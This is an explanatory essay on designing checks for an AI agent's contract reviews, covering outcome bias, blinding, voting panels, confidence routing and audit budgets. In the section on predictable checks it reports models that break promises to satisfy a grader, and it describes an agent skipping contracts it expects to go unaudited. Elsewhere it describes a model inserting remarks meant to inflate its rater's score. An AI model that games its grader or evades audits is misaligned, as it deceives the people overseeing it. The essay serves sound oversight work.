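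A proper test would show judges the same pieces of work with no outcome, a simulated outcome or the true outcome, assigned at random, and compare how often they accept good and bad work. Some simulated outcomes would have to be wrong, to measure how often they mislead judges. The company could run a small version with the pages of known quality from its blind comparison. Until then, it can use simulation to decide what to check. For instance, it could give another model the contracts without the agent's report and ask what would happen if each supplier tried to raise its prices in November. If the answer mentions a clause that the agent didn't flag, the lawyer can check the contract.

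### What an inaccurate simulator can and cannot do

Liang and colleagues argue that simulated hindsight helps even when the world model makes mistakes. The world model never receives the conversation as input, so the chatbot can't use it to make the predictions more favorable, and errors in those predictions don't reward the chatbot for lying.

Suppose the simulator is right about a television with probability *a*, regardless of what the chatbot said, and the rater relies only on the simulated outcome. Recommending an unsuitable television scores −*a* + (1 − *a*) = 1 − 2*a* on average, and recommending the cheapest suitable one scores 2*a* − 1. For *a* = 0.8 these are −0.6 and 0.6, so honest advice still scores higher, and the random errors largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons. Consistent with this, a chatbot trained with a much smaller world model still reached an average utility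 of 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the large one and −0.71 without hindsight.

Random errors don't cancel out in a single verdict. A lawyer who followed an 80% accurate simulator would accept 80% of good reviews and 20% of bad ones. If 70% of reviews are good, about 90% of the accepted ones would be good. The earlier figures were 81% for a judge who accepted half of the bad reviews and 91% for one who accepted a fifth of them. A careful lawyer would therefore do slightly worse by deferring to the simulator.

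Systematic errors are a problem for training too. If the simulator always predicts that one brand's televisions have 8K resolution, the chatbot earns reward by recommending that brand. Training will favour any recommendation that the simulator overrates, even if the chatbot does nothing to mislead it. In the shop, the simulator had to predict whether a product had a particular feature. Predicting whether a supplier will invoke a clause in 18 months is much harder, and there is less reason to assume that the errors are random.

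The rater is another weak point because it reads the conversation, so the chatbot can influence the rater even if it cannot influence the world model. In *OdysSim* (2026), researchers trained a model to imitate people in social situations and had a language model score its conversations. The trained model learned to insert remarks that the relationship deserved a perfect score, and the researchers had to add a detector to catch and penalise them.

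A rater also cannot judge consequences that the simulation leaves out. In a failure case from Liang and colleagues, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A cost $950 and option B cost $770. Both were suitable, but the chatbot trained with hindsight said only A was, and the shopper bought it, for a utility of 770/950, or 0.81. The simulated outcome covered only the product the shopper bought, so the rater would have seen a satisfied customer. The contract agent could do something similar by flagging a few obvious clauses and leaving out the others. The company would be pleased with the savings it made and never hear about those it missed.

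### When a known outcome rewards luck

Knowing the real outcome can mislead a judge, because bad work can turn out harmless by luck. If an agent reviewing a contract misses a renewal clause, the review is bad even if the supplier happens to go out of business before the renewal date and the mistake costs the company nothing.

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) showed that people tend to rate the same decision lower when it turns out badly. In one case, a physician decides on a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. Twenty students rated the decision on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. When asked afterwards, seven of the last eight students were sure that outcomes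 should not count, but their ratings still showed the bias.

In a later experiment, the bias led students to favour worse decisions. They read that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, with a red card winning each of them $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the proportions in the other. In some versions, the classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then switched. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red ones, but not after a red card. When the classmate switched after a red card and won again, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate decide for them and one became less willing. When the classmate switched after a black card and lost again, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

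The bias has replicated well. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) showed the heart operation scenario to 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a large difference of 1.1 standard deviations. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) repeated the test on a panel of more than 2,000 people. There, the operation that failed carried a 2% risk of death and the one that succeeded carried 8%, so the decision that failed had the better odds. People still rated it lower, 0.88 versus 1.66.

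Hindsight bias, a separate error, leads a judge to think that the agent should have seen the outcome coming. The classic experiments are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, and the evidence from replications is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replication attempts, lists one success with 890 people and a medium-sized effect (0.60 standard deviations), along with two failures. The failures may not be independent, because both tested a link with depressive symptoms and describe their results in almost the same words. One of them, *Hindsight Bias*, a study of 431 Brazilians, found a small effect (0.12) across all its comparisons combined. The bias probably exists, but its size seems to depend on the setting. Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage (2003), in *Hindsight bias*, cite a meta-analysis in which people with more experience of a task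 showed less of the bias, so a lawyer who reads contracts every day may be somewhat less prone to it.

Outcomes can still be useful evidence despite these biases. Baron and Hershey told their participants everything the physician knew, so the outcome could add nothing. They point out that an outcome is legitimate evidence when the judge knows less than the decision maker did, especially if the decision maker has a motive to deceive. A company that has seen only an agent's report is in that position. If a supplier raises its prices under a clause on page 14 that the report doesn't list, the company learns that the agent either missed the clause or left it out. If the company had already read the contract and the transcript, it would learn nothing new about the quality of the work from the price rise.

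Even when an outcome is evidence, it can be weak evidence. Suppose 30% of bad contract reviews are followed by a costly surprise within a year, as are 10% of good ones, for reasons no review could have prevented. A judge who accepted every review that wasn't followed by a surprise would accept 90% of the good ones and 70% of the bad ones. If 70% of all reviews are good, a year without a surprise raises the probability that a review was good only to 75%, while a surprise lowers it to 44%.

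Outcomes are much more informative over many tasks, because luck evens out. Fifty good reviews would lead to about five surprises, and fifty bad ones to about 15. Tomasik (2013) similarly argues in *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?* that judging by results can work best when there is room for trial and error, but that a judge who already knows a lot, or who can't make repeated attempts, should ask whether the decision was the best bet at the time.

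People may also need to see outcomes before they learn which AI to trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants talked to assistants with good, mixed or bad records. When participants got feedback after each conversation, an assistant's record affected how persuasive it was. Without feedback, all the assistants ended up highly persuasive, even those with bad records.

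### Scoring the decision and the outcome separately

A natural reply to the objection about luck is to give two scores, one for whether the work met the criteria the company wrote down beforehand and one for how things turned out.

| Against the written criteria | Outcome | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Met | Good | Leave the verdict as it is |
| Met | Bad | Look for bad luck, a missing criterion or a defect that the lawyer overlooked |
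| Missed | Good | Record a failure that happened to cost nothing |
| Missed | Bad | Record a failure and its cost |

Two boxes are unlikely to be enough if the same person fills in both after hearing the outcome. In the study by Aiyer and colleagues, the 44 people who said outcomes should not count still rated the decision 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. Most participants thought outcomes should count, so a typical judge may not find an instruction to ignore them reasonable.

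Some prompts may reduce hindsight bias and outcome bias. *Learning to Consider Alternative Causes* (Munnich, Hoffmann and colleagues) reports that several researchers have neutralised hindsight bias by asking people to consider how else things could have turned out. *Overcoming the outcome bias* (Sezer, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) tested possible remedies for outcome bias in five experiments. According to Aiyer and colleagues, the bias shrank when people had to think about the decision maker's intentions first. However, the 2016 paper needs independent replication. Other researchers have questioned the data in several papers by Francesca Gino, one of its four authors. Her co-authors then set up Many Co-Authors to record who had collected the data for their joint work, including this paper. The remedy is also harder to apply to AI agents, because their intentions are harder to establish than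 a person's.

It is safer to keep the outcome from whoever scores the decision. The company already does this if the lawyer records a verdict when the review is delivered and nobody may change it later. If a bad outcome gives the company a reason to re-examine the review, it should use a second lawyer who hasn't heard what happened. If the company only sends back reviews that ended badly, that lawyer will guess that something went wrong, so the company should also send some that ended well.

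The dated verdict also lets the company check the lawyer's calibration. Suppose the lawyer wrote down a 90% chance that the agent had missed no clause. One missed clause doesn't prove this forecast wrong, but if missed clauses turn up in four of ten reviews with the same forecast, the lawyer is overconfident. The true number of reviews with missed clauses may be higher, because a clause that nobody invokes may never be discovered.

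### Choosing the delay

Liang and colleagues prove a bound that helps a judge decide how long to wait before comparing two AI systems. Suppose utility arrives in every period, lies within fixed limits and counts γ times as much as in the period before. After *N* periods, the consequences still to come can make up at most a share γ^(*N*+1) of the largest possible overall difference between the systems. With γ = 0.9 per month, that maximum share is 48% after six months, 25% after a year and 7% after two years.

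The formula shows why waiting helps but leaves out the drawbacks. After two years, other events will have affected the results, the people involved may have left, and the company will probably be using a different agent. Consequences also tend to arrive on particular dates rather than evenly. If most of the contracts renew in January, postponing the rating from December to February adds nearly all the consequences that matter.

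The company should choose the rating date before the work starts, based on when the most important consequence will show. If it left the date open, the manager who bought the agent could ask for the rating while things were going well. When consequences arrive at very different times, it is better to set two dates and keep both ratings on record. A rating after six months might cover price rises, and another after 14 months, renewals.

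Some decisions have to be made before any outcome is known. The company has to accept or reject the review before the notice periods run out, so it must base its first judgment on the contracts and the transcript. The later rating can only improve the next decision, such as whether to use the agent again. The same is true for any work whose failure would be irreversible.

### Effects that nobody can attribute

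After a bad year, the company should count a loss against the agent only if it can trace each step from the agent's review to the loss. For example, the agent called a contract standard in its report, so the company gave no notice and the contract renewed at a higher price. If the company would have kept that supplier anyway, missing the clause didn't change the cost, but it is still a defect in the review.

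Success is even harder to trace. When a flag leads the company to cancel a contract, the renewal that would have shown the flag was correct never happens. Rejected reviews have no consequences either, so the company can't learn from outcomes how often the lawyer rejects good ones. To estimate that, it would have to recheck some rejected reviews against the contracts.

Over many tasks, random assignment can separate the agent's effect from everything else, as it did in METR's trial with programmers. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a design for cases where a person makes the final decision. Cases are randomly assigned to include an AI recommendation or not, and the recommendation can affect the result only through the person's decision. The company could have the agent review a random half of its next 200 contracts and a paralegal the other half, then compare how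 many in each half lead to costly surprises. With 100 contracts in each half, the difference between rates of 10% and 30% would be clear, but chance alone often produces a difference about as large as the one between 10% and 15%.

When the company has only one review to judge, it won't be able to explain some effects. It should label those effects unexplained and report a range, as it does for claims an auditor can't decide. If it traces four of ten unexpected costs to clauses the agent missed and can't explain three others, it should report that the agent's misses account for between four and seven of the ten.

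## Dividing limited checking time among judges and protocols

A company that applied every safeguard in full to one contract review could spend more time checking the review than a paralegal would have needed to do it. It has to choose among the safeguards, considering how they affect one another as well as how long they take. If the company fixes its criteria early, a verdict at delivery and a hindsight rating 14 months later can be compared because they use the same standard. Audits show the lawyer what to read next time. If all the false claims in one review were about scanned files, the lawyer should open the scanned files first in the next review. But transcripts can ruin a blind comparison by revealing which pages the agent wrote.

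### An order that preserves blinding

Forensic scientists have a similar problem. An examiner who has already seen a suspect's fingerprint may find its features in a smudged print from the crime scene. According to *Biased and Biasing*, this kind of circular reasoning played a role when the FBI wrongly identified a man named Mayfield, and the FBI's laboratory later put more emphasis on working in a fixed order. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains linear sequential unmasking, a method in which experts examine the actual evidence first, then receive other relevant information, starting with the least biasing and most objective. For example, a handwriting expert studies the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting.

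The company could order its own checks in the same way.

1. The company dates its statement of the intended outcome before the agent starts.
2. The engineer examines the transcript but doesn't tell the lawyer what it contains. If the agent left too many contracts unread, the review fails and the checking stops here.
3. The lawyer reads a random sample of contracts and lists the risky clauses before seeing anyone else's notes.
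4. The lawyer judges the unlabelled pages by the agent and the paralegal, and hands in the verdicts.
5. A colleague reveals the authors. The lawyer receives the engineer's findings and audits the agent's claims.
6. The lawyer reads the agent's explanation.
7. After the renewal dates, someone who has not seen the first verdict adds a hindsight rating.

Reading the transcript in the second step does no harm because someone else judges the pages. If one person has to do both jobs, they must judge the pages before reading the transcript.

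Nobody has tested this sequence on AI work. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a literature review, notes that it is unclear how investigators could apply sequential unmasking at a crime scene. It should be easier in an office, where a colleague can hold back a file. The third step is the most tempting to skip when time is short, but it probably matters most then. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists' judgments moved toward an AI's recommendation, especially under time pressure.

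### When several judges help

In the 18th century, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out why a jury can be more accurate than its members. Suppose each judge is right with probability *p*, which is more than one half, and the judges err independently. A majority of three is then right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

because either all three are right or exactly two are. For *p* = 0.75 this is 84%, and five such judges reach 90%. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) gives a proof that accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows.

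Real judges gain less from voting. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, individual raters without assistance were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority of about 5.5 ratings per sentence raised this only to 80.6%, less than three independent judges would achieve. (The appendix gives 84.7% for what appears to be the same vote, which is about what three independent judges would reach.)

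Unequal difficulty is one reason that adding judges may not make a majority vote more accurate. Suppose each lawyer is right 90% of the time on 70% of the contracts, but only 40% of the time on the rest, which have misleading wording. Each lawyer is then right 75% of the time overall. A majority of three would be right 79% of the time, and five would do barely better. With 101 lawyers, the majority would be right only 71% of the time, because it would nearly always be wrong about the misleading contracts. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as the number of judges grows, the majority gets wrong exactly those cases on which each judge is right less than half the time.

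Judges may also share mistakes because they had similar training. If ρ is the average correlation between their errors, *n* judges provide about as much independent information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand judges are worth about ten.

AI judges have much higher correlations than that. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from independent judges with the same individual error rates. Differences in difficulty, measured by how much the 100 people disagreed,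 explained only about 7% of the shortfall, or 14% with a finer measure. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

By the same formula, ten people were equivalent to between four and six independent judges. This comparison is biased in people's favor, however, because their own votes determined the right answers.

Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are no more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Although the models came from different companies, their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together gave about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

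A mixed panel of 11 stronger and weaker models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for those three models. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%). So adding more independent judges helps only if they are also reasonably accurate. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. The company's pages of known quality could serve as those examples.

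Shared errors also make comparisons between agents look more certain than they are. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues ran, one system seemed significantly better when they counted every vote separately, but not when they counted each test item once. If three lawyers judge the same 20 contracts, the company should treat their judgments as 20 pieces of evidence, not 60.

Voting is the wrong method for some questions. If one of three lawyers finds a missed renewal clause on page 14, the other two should check that page rather than outvote the lawyer who found it. If each lawyer independently has a 75% chance of noticing the clause, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.25³, or 98%, compared with 84% for a majority. Checking every reported finding against the contract keeps one lawyer's mistake from causing a false rejection. The company needs votes mainly for matters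 of judgment, such as whether an ambiguous clause counts as a renewal clause.

When votes are useful, the company can save time by asking a third judge only when the first two disagree. This always gives the same result as asking all three. If the judges are independent and each is right 75% of the time, the third is needed in 37.5% of cases. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a version in which a person and an AI judge independently and a second person breaks ties. On all ten datasets, which included skin cancer diagnosis and detecting faked videos, this was more accurate than the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. The average gain was 4.5 percentage points, and the second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases.

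The researchers calculated these results by combining judgments that people had already made alone, so they did not observe anyone working this way. The method did about 12 points worse in cases where the AI was wrong, because tie-breakers often made the same mistake as the AI. It did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. A company that worries mostly about the AI's mistakes should therefore also check some cases where the lawyer and the AI agree.

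When one of the most accurate people broke the ties, the method beat AI advice by 6 to 17 points, depending on the first person's ability, but with one of the least accurate it did 1 to 3 points worse. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the best judges for disagreements. The company could have a junior lawyer and an AI model judge the contracts separately, then send only the disputed ones to a senior lawyer.

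If the company wants to know how good the agent is on average, checking more contracts is usually better than checking the same ones twice. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which used three collections of emotion labels, a second label on an item was worth less than half as much as the first. Spreading a fixed budget over more items did better at all 15 budgets tested, and significantly better at 14. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which used crowd workers to evaluate explanations of neural networks, also found that one or two raters per item gave the smallest error for most budgets. Neither task is much like reading contracts, but the finding should carry over because the company learns nothing about the other contracts from a second reading of one.

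### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

A company can also let an AI rater settle the cases it is confident about and have people judge the rest. Jain and colleagues had their AI fact-checker assess each sentence 50 times, and used the share of valid answers that agreed with the most common verdict as its confidence. People judged the 280 of 1,918 sentences for which this share was 62% or less. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority of unaided people 71.3%. The overall gain is the share of cases sent to people multiplied by their advantage on those cases:

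(280 / 1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

Accuracy therefore rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%. When people also saw the evidence the AI had found, their majority judgment was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

Routing also saves a lot of time. At the unaided raters' average of 25.2 ratings an hour, collecting 5.5 ratings per sentence takes about 419 hours for all sentences and 61 hours for the doubtful ones alone. The real saving is probably somewhat smaller, since doubtful sentences take longer to rate.

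The accuracy gains may also be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result. The people who saw evidence also included raters from earlier rounds, who had more practice. In a later round, routing reached 90.3% without evidence and 90.5% with it.

Routing depends on the AI being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. If its confidence had been unrelated to its accuracy, the AI would have been right on about 87.7% of the 280 sentences, as on the others. People would have been right on 80.6%, so sending them those sentences would have lowered overall accuracy to 86.7%. An AI that is overconfident by the same amount on every case does less damage, because the company can raise the threshold. The AI's high-confidence errors are the worst, because no person sees them.

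Such errors were common even though the AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated. The AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, and only 111 of these were among the 280 that people judged, so the other 125 went unchecked. A company that uses routing should therefore also send the lawyer a random sample of the cases where the AI is confident.

The lawyer shouldn't know which cases are which or see the AI's confidence. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, people thought two faces looked more alike when told a computer had given the pair a high similarity score, although the scores were random.

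The confidence score shouldn't come from the agent whose work the lawyer is judging, because the agent could avoid scrutiny by reporting high confidence. The company could instead have another model read each contract several times, then send the lawyer the contracts where its readings differ. This will still miss any clause that the model overlooks every time.

### When the agent can predict the check

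An agent may behave differently if it knows what the check rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. Both copies were then given a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

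A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In tests of coding style, models also sided with the grader more often as training went on. The researchers planted these beliefs about the grader in models that OpenAI never released in this form, so the percentages don't show how often the agents people use behave this way.

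The study still matters to a principal because an agent that tries to do what people want and an agent that tries to satisfy the grader act the same whenever the grader rewards what people want. Passing a familiar check is therefore weak evidence of how an agent behaves where nobody checks. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a simple mathematical model rather than measuring real systems, hypothesises that varying the checks during training could make this problem worse, because working out what earns reward is a strategy that succeeds under any check.

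A company can cause a similar problem without training a model. If it rewrites the agent's instructions until the reviews pass its audit, the new instructions may help only with passing the audit. The company should keep at least one check whose results never influence the instructions.

Some safeguards work even if the agent knows all about them, while others need an element of surprise.

| Safeguard | What the agent may know | What it must not be able to predict |
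|---|---|---|
| Written statement | Everything | Nothing |
| Tests and checklists | The requirements | The particular tests that the company holds back |
| Blind comparison | That it will take place | Nothing, as long as the judge doesn't know the author |
| Transcript | That software records every action | Nothing, as long as the agent can't alter the record |
| Spot audit | The size of the sample and how the company draws it | Which claims are in the sample |
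| Routing by confidence | That doubtful cases go to a person | How to make a doubtful case look certain |
| Hindsight rating | The date and the criteria | Nothing, but the agent must not be able to influence the rater |

The spot audit procedure doesn't need to be secret, as long as the agent can't predict which contracts will be checked. If the lawyer always reads the eight largest, an agent that has learned this can skip nine small ones and never get caught. The agent can't know which contracts are safe to skip if a colleague draws the eight at random after delivery.

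Keeping a check secret doesn't fix it if it measures the wrong thing. An agent could learn to pass the engineer's check by opening every file and ignoring the contents, so the lawyer still has to read some contracts in full.

### Ten hours for the contract review

How the company should spend ten hours depends on what a mistake would cost. In this example, with invented numbers, a missed clause costs €45,000 at high stakes and €2,000 at low stakes, and a needless second reading costs €5,000 in either case. An hour of checking costs €150, a lawyer needs half an hour to read a contract, and 70% of the agent's reviews are good.

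The stakes limit how much any check can be worth. Without checking, the company should accept every low-stakes review, losing an average of 0.3 × €2,000, or €600, per review. It should reject every high-stakes review, losing an average of 0.7 × €5,000, or €3,500. Even a perfect check couldn't save more than these amounts. Ten hours of checking cost €1,500, which is too much for one low-stakes review, but the company could spread those hours over five.

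| Task | Low stakes: five reviews | High stakes: one review |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer lists the text received, file changes and messages sent | 1.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| The lawyer searches all the contracts for terms of their own choosing | 2.5 hours | 1 hour |
| The lawyer reads random contracts in full | 5 hours (two per review) | 4 hours (eight contracts) |
| The lawyer reads contracts on which another AI model disagrees with the agent | – | 2.5 hours (five contracts) |
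| A second lawyer rereads contracts that the first found clean | – | 1 hour (two contracts) |
| The lawyer follows up any errors | 1 hour | 1 hour |

The hours don't include writing the statement. They also leave out the blind comparison, which the company needs only when choosing between reviewers.

When stakes are low, the main purpose of checking is to notice if the agent gets worse. If it began missing clauses in nine of every 40 contracts, the ten contracts that the lawyer reads in full would include at least one of the nine more than 90% of the time. A single missed clause would probably go unnoticed, but at €2,000 the company can accept that.

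At high stakes, the result depends on how the agent usually fails. Assume that its bad reviews miss a clause in only one contract, and that the searches and the other AI model together expose such a clause 70% of the time. The eight random contracts include it 20% of the time. If these checks work independently, they all miss it with probability 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. A review that passes is then good with a probability of

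0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.24) ≈ 91%

This is just above the company's 90% requirement. If the lawyer had spent all ten hours reading 20 random contracts, the figure would have been 82%, and the company would have had to reject the review. But if the searches and the other model find only half of such clauses, the mixed plan reaches 85%. The company should plant errors to measure what share they find before relying on that rate.

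Even at 91%, the checking costs more than it saves. Accepting the reviews that pass would lose €3,240 on average, only €260 less than rejecting every review unchecked, and the ten hours of checking cost €1,500. If bad reviews instead miss clauses in nine contracts, the same plan would accept at most about 3% of the bad reviews and save roughly €3,100. The company should therefore look at its past audits before committing the ten hours. If this agent tends to miss single clauses, having people do the high-stakes review from the start would be cheaper.
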